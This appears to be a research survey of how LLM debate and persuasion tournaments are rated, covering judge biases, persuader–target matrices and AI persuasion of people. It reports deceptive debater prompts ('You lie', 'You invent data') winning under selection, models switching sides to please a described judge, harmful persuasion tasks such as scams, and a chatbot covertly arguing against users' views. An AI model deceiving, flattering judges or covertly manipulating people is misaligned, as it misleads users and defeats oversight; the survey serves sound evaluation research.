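In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) measured both persuasiveness and accuracy, and later studies borrowed much of their design. The questions came from a reading test about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Each debater defended one of two answers for three rounds, in at most 150 words per round. Both wrote at the same time, so neither had the last word. A tool marked which quotations really came from the story, and the judge was told to trust only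 those.

The 20 debaters were versions of four models, including GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. Some versions wrote several arguments each round and submitted the one that GPT-4-Turbo rated most persuasive. Others revised their arguments after criticism. Each debater met four opponents under a Swiss schedule, which covered 40 of the 190 possible pairings. The debaters argued both sides of each question. The judge was also GPT-4-Turbo, and it read every transcript twice, with the debaters' order reversed the second time.

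Khan and colleagues then chose the Elo ratings whose predicted win rates came closest to the actual ones. Unlike a Bradley-Terry fit, this method doesn't guarantee that each debater's predicted total wins match the actual total. They also fitted separate ratings for debaters defending right and wrong answers.

Debaters were more persuasive when they were right, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. In mirror-play, where a model debates a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy on new questions also rose with the debaters' rating. When both sides were GPT-4-Turbo, each choosing the best of 16 arguments, model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without a debate. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. An accuracy of 76% implies a gap of about 200 Elo points between defending the right answer and defending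 the wrong one.

When one model argued for a single answer and the judge could only question it, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate. Persuasiveness therefore seems to improve the judge's accuracy only when the model has an opponent.

GPT-4-Turbo selected the arguments and judged the debates, so the highest-rated debaters may have been those whose arguments best matched its preferences. To check this, Khan and colleagues had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same matches. The win rates and ratings changed, but stronger debaters still made the judges more accurate.

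Stronger judges also produced a wider range of ratings. One possible reason is that weak judges guess more often. Suppose a good judge picks debater A over debater B 80% of the time, which is a gap of 241 Elo points. A judge that guesses on a third of the debates, and otherwise agrees with the good one, picks A 70% of the time, reducing the gap to 147 points. Rating gaps therefore aren't comparable between judges.

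### Where the link to accuracy fails

More persuasive debaters may make judges more accurate only when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*, Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa (2024) ran a round robin of seven debaters on school mathematics problems, where the judge needed no hidden text. More persuasive debaters didn't make the judges more accurate, and debate gave judges no consistent advantage over answering alone. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes the earlier evidence as mixed, with some of the better results coming when debaters can present evidence that the judge can't otherwise see.

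Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, used two rating systems for the same kind of debate. Their "persuasion Elo" rated debating prompts by how often they won. Their "truth Elo" treated the two debaters as a team and the question as their opponent. The team won if the judge chose the right answer. In each of 20 generations, the researchers dropped the lower-rated half of the prompts and had a language model write variations on the rest. All the debaters were Qwen2.5 models.

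In one run with the smallest model, persuasion ratings correlated at 0.89 with accuracy on new questions. That figure is probably inflated, because the pool included a group of prompts that the researchers had deliberately kept bad. Dropping that group would better show whether the rating can distinguish among competent debaters. In the run shown in most detail, prompts based on rational argument led for most of its generations, but prompts based on deception overtook them in the last two. The deceptive prompts began with instructions such as "You lie" and "You invent data". Selecting for wins can therefore favour dishonest strategies, even if persuasiveness and accuracy are correlated across the whole pool.

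### Arguing against one's own beliefs

Many real debates are about questions with no agreed answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used 145 such questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They first asked each model for its view several times and kept only questions on which every model's answer stayed the same when they reworded the question. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku. Every pair of debaters met and argued both sides.

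When both debaters wrote at the same time, o3 had a rating of 111, Claude Sonnet 4 had 13, GPT-4o had −35 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had −88. Carro and colleagues used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether these differences could be due to chance. It compares the probability of the results under the fitted ratings with their probability if every debate were a coin flip. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. With four debaters, it would exceed 7.8 by chance only 5% of the time. The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹⁶, implies a statistic of at least about 78.

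This rules out that the four debaters were equally persuasive to this judge, although the exact probability is too optimistic because the test treats debates on the same question as independent. The test doesn't check whether one number per debater describes the results well. In a perfect rock-paper-scissors cycle, the best-fitting ratings are all equal, so the test would detect no difference between debaters even if every match were lopsided. Comparing the published win rates with those the ratings predict is more informative.

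| Pairing | Actual win rate | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| o3 against Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 64% |
| o3 against GPT-4o | 69% | 70% |
| o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 against GPT-4o | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% | 64% |
| GPT-4o against Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 58% |

The largest error is about 4 percentage points and there is no cycle, so the ratings summarise these six pairings well. But four debaters form only four groups of three, so this is weak evidence about larger pools.

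All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is hard, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave 24 verdicts on each question, and on average 84.5% of them favoured the same side, whichever model argued it. Most models would give the same answer to many of the dilemmas, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, so a debater arguing for its own belief was often arguing for the judge's belief too. Asking the judge for its view before the debate, and comparing only questions on which it disagreed with the debater, would help to separate the two explanations.

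A different judge, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments that each model made for and against its own belief. It usually rated the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported, although the models won more debates when arguing for their beliefs. The two judges had different tasks, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but ranking debaters by argument quality could give a different order from ranking them by wins.

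In another version of the tournament, the debaters took turns, and the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings. To correct for this, organisers have to run a new debate with the speaking order reversed. They can't just reorder the transcript for the judge, because the second speaker's arguments reply to the first's.

Debaters may also adapt to the judge. When Carro and colleagues let a model choose its side and described to it a judge who would disagree with its beliefs, the model often switched to the side the judge would prefer. Khan and colleagues had a new judge read old transcripts, which shows how the verdicts change but not how the debaters would have argued before the new judge.

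### Formal winners and human impressions

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (August 2026), Robinson, Williams and colleagues ranked the same debaters by two standards. The debaters were 13 computer-science students and nine AI agents. The agents were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three versions: a basic one, one that divided the work among several sub-agents, and one that added retrieval from a database of political arguments. The debaters held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare.

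One ranking used the results of debates held under formal rules. Debaters could make a claim, ask for reasons, give reasons, question a claim, concede or retract. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's original claim or retracting its own. If neither happened within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person took part, the debate was a draw.

For the other ranking, members of the public read two short excerpts from different debates, both by speakers on the same political side, and chose the more persuasive speaker. Each of the 231 possible pairs of debaters appeared in six comparisons, and seven readers judged each comparison, for a total of 9,702 judgments. Robinson and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to both sets of results.

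| Debater | Rank by readers' impressions | Rank by formal result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with sub-agents and retrieval | 1st | 13th |
| Grok 3 with sub-agents and retrieval | 2nd | 14th |
| Mistral Medium, basic | 8th | 2nd |
| Student 10 | 15th | 1st |
| Student 9 | 22nd | 10th |

The AI agents took the top nine places in the readers' ranking. In the formal ranking, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. The two rankings put 38% of pairs in opposite orders, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings, and their rank correlation is about 0.40.

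Even that modest agreement arises because the AI agents rank above the students on average by both standards. The correlation is −0.37 among the nine agents and 0.04 among the 13 students. With so few debaters, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, but there is no sign that readers' impressions predict formal results within either group.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models are better at sounding persuasive than at arguing logically, but the formal ranking is weak evidence for this. No outside judge checked the logic, and a model lost only when it classified its own words as a concession or retraction. The ranking can therefore penalize a model for admitting a good point, and a model that never concedes or retracts a claim can't lose, however bad its arguments are. The AI agents also did better than the students even in this ranking, with a mean rank of 8 compared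 with 14.

The formal ranking is also based on few debates. The students averaged about five each, and none faced a Mistral agent. Robinson and colleagues point out that 192 debates exceed *n* ln *n*, a known threshold for recovering a Bradley-Terry ranking, which is about 68 for 22 debaters. But this rule describes how the number of matches has to grow with the size of the pool, and it leaves out a constant that could be large, so it doesn't guarantee that 192 debates are enough. Robinson and colleagues give no margins of error for either ranking.

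The readers' ranking is more repeatable because each pair of debaters had 42 judgments. Individual readers agreed only slightly with one another, but averaging removed much of the noise. Readers on the political right, who supplied 14% of the judgments, produced nearly the same ranking as the whole group. A large panel can therefore produce a stable ranking even on a matter of taste, though stability isn't evidence that it measures good reasoning.

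How models compare with people also depends on which people take part. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B held 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters, and five people rated each debate. The model won 51% of them and came sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. In the readers' ranking, by contrast, every AI agent placed above the students.

### Judges with circular preferences

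A judge can create a cycle even when the debaters' skills would not, as in the earlier example of a judge who counted the issues each debater won and ignored the margins. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) looked for such cycles in the preferences of GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. These models judged separate answers to the same instruction rather than debates. Because neither answer could respond to the other, any cycle had to come from how the judge compared them.

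When GPT-4-Turbo judged three models of similar quality, its preferences were non-transitive on 8.5% of instructions, compared with 4.0% for three models far apart in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 21% and 23% whichever models it judged. But these counts include near-ties, such as when the judge rates A level with B and B level with C but prefers A to C, which is inconsistent but not a cycle. When Xu and colleagues removed the near-tie category, the rate was below 3% for both judges.

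Averaging over all the instructions left no three-model cycles in a table of 20 models when the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, read each pair of answers in both orders. When it read each pair only once, in a random order, one cycle appeared, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Milder departures from additivity remained in the full table. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also a contestant, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under additivity, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72% of the time.

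Departures of this size can reorder models that are close together. Many automatic leaderboards compare every model with one fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues tried each of the 20 models as the baseline and found that, on average, two of the resulting rankings put only 61% of models in the same place. This measure is strict, since two nearly equal models can easily swap places, but the result shows that the choice of baseline matters.

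Their remedy is a round robin with a Bradley-Terry fit. Compared with the fixed-baseline ranking, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964 and reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order from about 17 to 13 out of 190. Correcting the fixed-baseline ranking for the judge's preference for long answers had already made a bigger difference, reducing that number from about 35 to 17.

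A full round robin requires many debates, so Xu and colleagues also propose Swim, a schedule similar to a Swiss tournament. A new model first faces a randomly chosen opponent and gets a provisional rating. It then repeatedly faces the closest-rated model it hasn't yet met, and Swim updates the ratings each time. On a leaderboard of M models, the new model needs about log₂ M opponents, so 6 instead of 64 when M is 64. Swim's rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's almost as well as the full round robin's did.

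The saving could be even more useful in debate, where each new pairing needs new conversations as well as new verdicts. But Swim assumes that a few close opponents are enough to place a model. Debaters respond to each other, so their arguments can produce cycles in addition to any the judge produces. When three debaters form a cycle, organisers can look for its source by having several other judges read the same transcripts. The cycle probably comes from the debaters' arguments if it persists under all the judges, and from the judge if it appears under only one.

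### Position bias

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were more often non-transitive when the order of the answers affected its choice. Averaging over both orders stops this position bias from favouring either side, but it pulls win rates towards 50%, as in the PsychePass tournament of AI counsellors. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *OSCAR* that this shift makes the judge look worse at telling good answers from bad ones, and they calculate by how much.

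They model the log-odds that a judge picks the first of two answers as

γ(*s*ₐ − *s*_b) + β

Here *s*ₐ and *s*_b are the qualities of the first and second answers, γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality, and β is its preference for the first position. Let D be the judge's net preference for the first of two equally good answers, meaning the share of times it picks the first minus the share of times it picks the second. After averaging over both orders, the judge's apparent sensitivity for answers of similar quality is about

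γ(1 − D²)

A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so its apparent sensitivity is 36% of the true value. A small gap in quality worth 10 Elo points would appear to be worth less than 4.

This matters most when organisers combine several judges and give more weight to those that seem more sensitive. OSCAR jointly estimates the candidates' ratings and each judge's sensitivity, position bias, preference for length and preference for its own model family. Liu and colleagues tested it on 65,208 published judgments of separate answers, from four datasets with 10 to 20 judges each. One judge, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, picked the first answer more than 99% of the time when it saw the same pair in both orders. For 15 judges in one dataset, the loss of sensitivity closely matched the formula.

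Adding the position term reduced the error in predicting new judgments by 14% to 23%. Much of that improvement is unsurprising, since the order of the answers helps to predict a biased judge's next choice, and it does not show that the candidates' ratings became more accurate. On one dataset, the corrected ratings put GPT-4 above Claude v1, as human voters did, while the uncorrected ratings reversed that order. The corrected ratings also predicted human votes better, but the error fell by only about 1.5%. The correction seems to matter more for deciding which judges to trust than for ranking the candidates.

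The same model could rate debaters who write at the same time, because the judge can read their arguments in either order. When debaters take turns, however, a position term would combine the judge's position bias with the real advantage of replying last.

### Using several judges

Adding judges shows how much a ranking depends on any one of them. In the mathematics debates run by Panickssery and colleagues, four judges ranked the same seven debaters differently. GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, and Llama 2 7B sided most often with Llama 2 13B. Both GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last, but neither Llama judge did. Four judges are too few to establish a general rule, but the results are consistent with judges favouring models like themselves.

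A majority vote doesn't always solve the problem, because a panel can produce a cycle even if every judge on it is consistent. In the earlier debate over cost, safety and fairness, three judges might each care about only one of those issues. Each judge would rank the debaters in a clear order, but A would beat B, B would beat C and C would beat A, each time by two votes to one. If the organisers publish only the majority verdicts, readers might conclude that the cycle comes from the debaters' styles countering one another, when it comes from the judges' different priorities. Publishing a separate payoff matrix for each judge would show which explanation is right.

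Adding more judges from the same developers may not help either. Suppose all the debaters and judges come from two model families, and every judge splits its votes evenly between them. The two families could be equally good and the judges fair, or one family could be better, with its own judges undervaluing it and the other family's judges favouring their own side. Liu and colleagues prove that no amount of data from such a panel can distinguish these cases. Adding a judge from a third family that has no debater in the tournament makes it possible to distinguish them.

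## Persuasion tournaments

In a persuasion match, one agent (the persuader) tries to change the mind of the other (the target), and the organisers compare the target's beliefs before and after the conversation. Unlike a debate, where both sides address a judge, the match doesn't need a third party to pick a winner. But the score comes from the target's own answers, so a high score could mean that the persuader is skilled or that the target is easily persuaded.

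Persuading and resisting persuasion require different abilities. In SOCIALGYM's game of hidden saboteurs, GPT-5-mini played better as a loyal player than as a saboteur, and an agent that argues well may similarly be easy to persuade. Each agent therefore needs separate ratings for persuading and resisting persuasion.

### Two ratings for each agent

Let Pᵢ be agent *i*'s persuading rating and Rⱼ be agent *j*'s resisting rating. On the Elo scale, the probability that *i* persuades *j* is

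1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Pᵢ)/400))

The persuader succeeds half the time when Pᵢ equals Rⱼ. Adding the same number to every Pᵢ and Rⱼ changes no prediction, so a single anchor fixes both scales.

Organisers could instead have every pair play twice, swapping roles, and base a single rating on who persuaded whom more often. Under the formula, the gap between *i*'s log-odds of persuading *j* and *j*'s log-odds of persuading *i* is proportional to (Pᵢ + Rᵢ) − (Pⱼ + Rⱼ). This rating therefore captures only the sum of an agent's two ratings, and that sum is the same for all three invented agents.

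| Agent | Persuading | Resisting | Sum | Persuades X | Persuades Y | Persuades Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 150 | −150 | 0 | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Z | −150 | 150 | 0 | 50% | 30% | 15% |

AI systems X, Y and Z could tie in every pairing even though X is the most persuasive and Z is the hardest to persuade. X might persuade Y 70% of the time, for example, and Y might persuade X equally often. An evaluator worried about manipulation should be most concerned about X, while a company that wants an agent to deal with salespeople should choose Z.

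The formula also assumes that persuaders rank in the same order against every target. Organisers can check this only by testing the persuaders against several targets.

### The convincer–skeptic matrix

Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, tested every pairing of nine open models, with each model serving as both persuader and target. The persuader wrote one message about a statement from a collection of propaganda, in the voice of one of 18 invented people. The target, also in character, answered five questions about the statement with and without the message. The score was the distance between the two sets of answers, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if nothing changed.

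The results depended far more on the target than on the persuader. Averaged over all targets, the persuaders' scores ranged only from about 0.12 to 0.15. Averaged over all persuaders, the targets' scores ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 0.25 for Phi-3-mini. Nearly every persuader had a large effect on Phi-3-mini and almost none on the DeepSeek model. When these two played each other, the DeepSeek model scored 0.26 as persuader and Phi-3-mini scored 0.04 in the same role.

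With a spread like this, a merged rating mostly measures resistance. Mistral-Nemo was the strongest persuader but also one of the easiest models to persuade. Subtracting the change it underwent from the change it caused gives it a rating of about −0.1. The DeepSeek model was only fifth as a persuader, but it would get about +0.1 and rank far above Mistral-Nemo.

Roy suggests that strong persuaders also tend to be easily persuaded, perhaps because persuading and being persuaded both depend on flexible reasoning. Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3-mini fit this pattern, but Llama 3.1 8B was the second-best persuader and the third most resistant target. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between persuading and resisting is about −0.2, which is too weak to establish a pattern with so few models.

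Even two ratings may be too few, because one target's resistance seems to have depended on which model was persuading it. Messages from the four Qwen models changed Qwen1.5-14B's answers by about 0.01 or less. Yet it ranked only fourth for resistance, behind the DeepSeek model's average of 0.04, so the other five persuaders must have averaged roughly 0.06 or more against it. Those five were not that much stronger in general, since the best persuader's average was only 26% above the worst's.

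The score also ignores direction. Persuaders could argue for or against the statement, and a message that pushed the target away from the persuader's position counted as much as one that worked. A target would also look easy to persuade if its answers changed whenever its prompt got longer. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) shows why a control condition matters. It tested whether changes of stance lasted through eight unrelated exchanges, and for a Llama model, lasting changes were most common in the condition without any persuasion tactic.

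An earlier tournament also found that targets varied much more than persuaders. Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024), in *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*, paired eight models on 100 moral dilemmas and counted how often the target switched to the other action. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B were among the easiest targets, switching in almost half of the cases. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the most resistant targets in Roy's study, which used different questions, shorter exchanges and invented characters, so a resisting rating from one set-up may not carry over to another.

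### Stable persuaders and changeable targets

In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) tested five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3 Haiku) in all 25 combinations of persuader and target. The persuaders argued for contested opinions and for false answers to factual questions, using either one message or up to four. Targets rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and the researchers adjusted each change for the starting score, because a target that starts at 4 can rise by only one point.

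The ranking of persuaders changed little across conditions. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were the most persuasive, about 30% more effective than Claude 3 Haiku, which came last. The ranking of targets varied more. GPT-4o was the hardest to persuade of an opinion with a single message, but in longer conversations it was easier to persuade than GPT-4o-mini. When persuaders argued for false answers, the GPT models were over 50% more resistant than the next most resistant target. A single persuasiveness rating per model might be enough for these data, but a resistance rating would have to specify the kind of claim and the length of the conversation.

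Bozdag and colleagues later added newer models, including o4-mini. On matters of opinion, o4-mini was both the most persuasive model and the hardest to persuade.

Weaker persuaders sometimes adopted the target's view, and the target then reported agreeing with them even though it still rejected the original claim. Bozdag and colleagues think this explains why Claude 3 Haiku appeared surprisingly effective at spreading misinformation. To check the reported scores, they had targets choose from a list of stances on the exact claim. On misinformation, GPT-4o-mini's choices matched its reported agreement 98% of the time, but Llama-3.3-70B's matched only 69% of the time. Some of the measured difference in resistance between models may therefore come from how reliably they report their positions. Organisers can reduce the problem by restating the original claim before the final question and flagging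 conversations in which the persuader changed sides.

### When a target should change its mind

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) defines resistance as one minus the persuader's success rate, in tests where the persuader always argues for a false answer. A model that ignored every argument would get a perfect score, although a good target should resist false claims but accept correct arguments.

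Suppose instead that in half the conversations the target starts out wrong and the persuader argues for the truth, and in the other half the target starts out right and the persuader argues for a falsehood.

| Target | Accepts true claims | Accepts false claims | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Gullible | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Discerning | 80% | 20% | 80% |

A test with only false claims would rank the stubborn target first, and so would a single resistance rating that combined true and false claims, because that target gives way least often. It is better to rate resistance to true and false claims separately and report the gap between them. Each persuader should argue for both kinds, since true claims may be easier to defend.

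*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes an online quiz in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised participants' accuracy when it argued for right answers and lowered it when it argued for wrong ones. It was more persuasive than paid human persuaders in both cases.

Opinions and moral dilemmas have no answer key, but some cases are clearer than others. When Llama 3.1 70B tried to persuade Claude 3 Haiku, Haiku's probability of choosing a given action changed by an average of 0.49 on ambiguous dilemmas, but by only 0.06 on clear-cut ones. So a target that is easily persuaded in ambiguous cases may still be firm in clear-cut ones. Another check is to have the same persuader argue for a claim in one conversation and against it in another. A target that gives in both times is probably responding to pressure rather than to the arguments.

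### What a single target cannot show

To avoid running a full matrix, many studies give every persuader the same target. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target. Its design draws on Bayesian persuasion, a theory in which a sender chooses what information to reveal and a rational receiver updates its beliefs. The persuaders included DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 changed the target's position substantially more than weaker ones.

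To check the receiver, Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 transcripts. The results suggested that it changed its beliefs in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. But DeepSeek-R1 was the sender in every transcript, so the check doesn't show whether people would rank the senders in the same order.

A study with a single target can't produce resisting ratings or show whether the persuaders would rank in the same order against another target. The target may also be too firm or too pliable to separate them. Two persuaders 100 points apart succeed 57% and 43% of the time against a target whose resisting rating is halfway between their persuading ratings, and telling them apart takes about 190 conversations each by the usual statistical standards. Against a target 500 points more resistant, they succeed 7% and 4% of the time, and telling them apart takes about 950 conversations each.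 In Roy's matrix, a study that used only the DeepSeek model as its target would have made all nine persuaders look harmless.

Some models also refuse persuasion tasks. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, gave eight models 472 harmful persuasion tasks, such as financial scams, with GPT-4o as the usual target. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of them and Mistral-7B accepted most. If organisers count refusals as failures, a model's rating as a persuader reflects both skill and willingness, but if they leave refusals out, each model is rated on a different set of tasks. Organisers can avoid both problems by reporting refusal rates separately and comparing models only on tasks that all of them accepted.

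Developers can also train persuaders against simulated targets, which risks teaching the persuader the weaknesses of one model. Cheng and You trained a small Llama model this way and found that its gains carried over to other target models. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports a similar result with a different training method. Both results are evidence against overfitting to a single model, but the new targets were still language models and may share weaknesses that people don't have.

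### AI persuaders against people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI and human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with people. The AI persuaders were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-4o. In the first of four studies, participants rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers measured each effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

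| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The tournament in the second row had 1,154 entrants, who competed over four elimination rounds to persuade people drawn from a shared pool. Entrants never faced one another, so each score estimated only the ability to persuade. The top performers' later success suggests that the tournament identified real skill, though they also had more practice and larger bonuses than the randomly chosen group.

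In a second study, 43 of the debaters returned after coaching with the AI that had beaten them. The AI still led by 4.1 points when its replies had no limit and averaged 294 words. When the researchers limited its replies to about the length and speed of a debater's, roughly 50 words every minute and a half, the AI and the debaters tied. Organisers should therefore treat reply length and speed as part of an agent's settings and report persuading ratings for a stated limit.

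The choice of human targets also affected the AI's lead. Across these two studies, it was 8.7 points among people who began with fairly low agreement and 3.7 among those who began with fairly high agreement. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the second group had less room to increase its agreement.

The AI persuaders were also better at changing people's behaviour. In another of the studies, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

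These experiments show that current AI systems can out-persuade skilled people in text conversations. But their main comparisons pool the AI models, and all the targets were people, so the experiments don't test whether a ranking based on AI targets would hold for human ones.

### Do the models differ in their effect on people?

A persuasion ranking would be of little use if all models were equally persuasive to people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants. They found no overall difference between language models and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.09) and no significant difference between model families. The estimate for Claude 3 models relative to GPT-4 models was −0.10, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.10, so the data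 are still consistent with a sizeable gap.

The studies were also poorly suited to comparing models. All the Claude results came from interactive conversations and all the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 results from single messages, so differences between these models could not be separated from differences in format. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for format and topic, some model differences became significant, but GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 appeared more persuasive than GPT-4. They warn that this analysis may be overfitted, since it estimates six coefficients from 12 results.

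The meta-analysis's literature search ended in May 2025, before most of the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested existed, so it doesn't contradict their finding that AI persuaders now have an advantage. Nor does it show that models are equally persuasive. The quiz study tested both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 and found that persuasiveness depended on the model.

### Comparing the two kinds of ranking

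The most direct test would have the same set of models persuade both people and model targets on the same claims, then compare the two rankings. None of the studies described here does this with more than a few models. Bozdag and colleagues come closest. In their single-message test, Claude 3 Opus was more persuasive than Claude 3 Haiku, which was more persuasive than Claude 2, the same order as in an earlier study with human participants. The match is encouraging, but two unrelated rankings of three models would agree one time in six.

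Their results also suggest that asking a model which argument is more persuasive is a poor substitute for measuring how its beliefs change. When three models had to pick which of two arguments people had found more persuasive, they were right 49% to 55% of the time, which is close to chance.

Researchers could also use human data to decide which kind of simulated target to trust. In an earlier example, a persuader with only trivial arguments ranked first or second against language-model targets but last against a target built on an explicit probability model. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* includes belief reports from people in 255 conversations, but GPT-5 was the persuader in all of them, so researchers can't use them to test which target ranks persuaders as human targets would.

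The cost of human participants probably explains why such comparisons are rare. The first study by Hackenburg and colleagues had about 1,000 conversations per group of human persuaders, which gave margins of error of about ±1.5 points. Separating two models whose effects differ by one point would therefore take more than 2,000 conversations for each. A cheaper first step would be to test whether a few models that are far apart in the model-target ranking keep the same order with human participants.

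Even if a ranking held for human audiences, it would apply only to conversations in which the persuader gets to make its case. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, some got a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. The covert chatbot seldom had an opportunity to argue, so the comparison doesn't show that hidden arguments are weaker once they are made. Two chatbots with the same persuasion rating could therefore have very different effects on public opinion if one has many more chances to argue.
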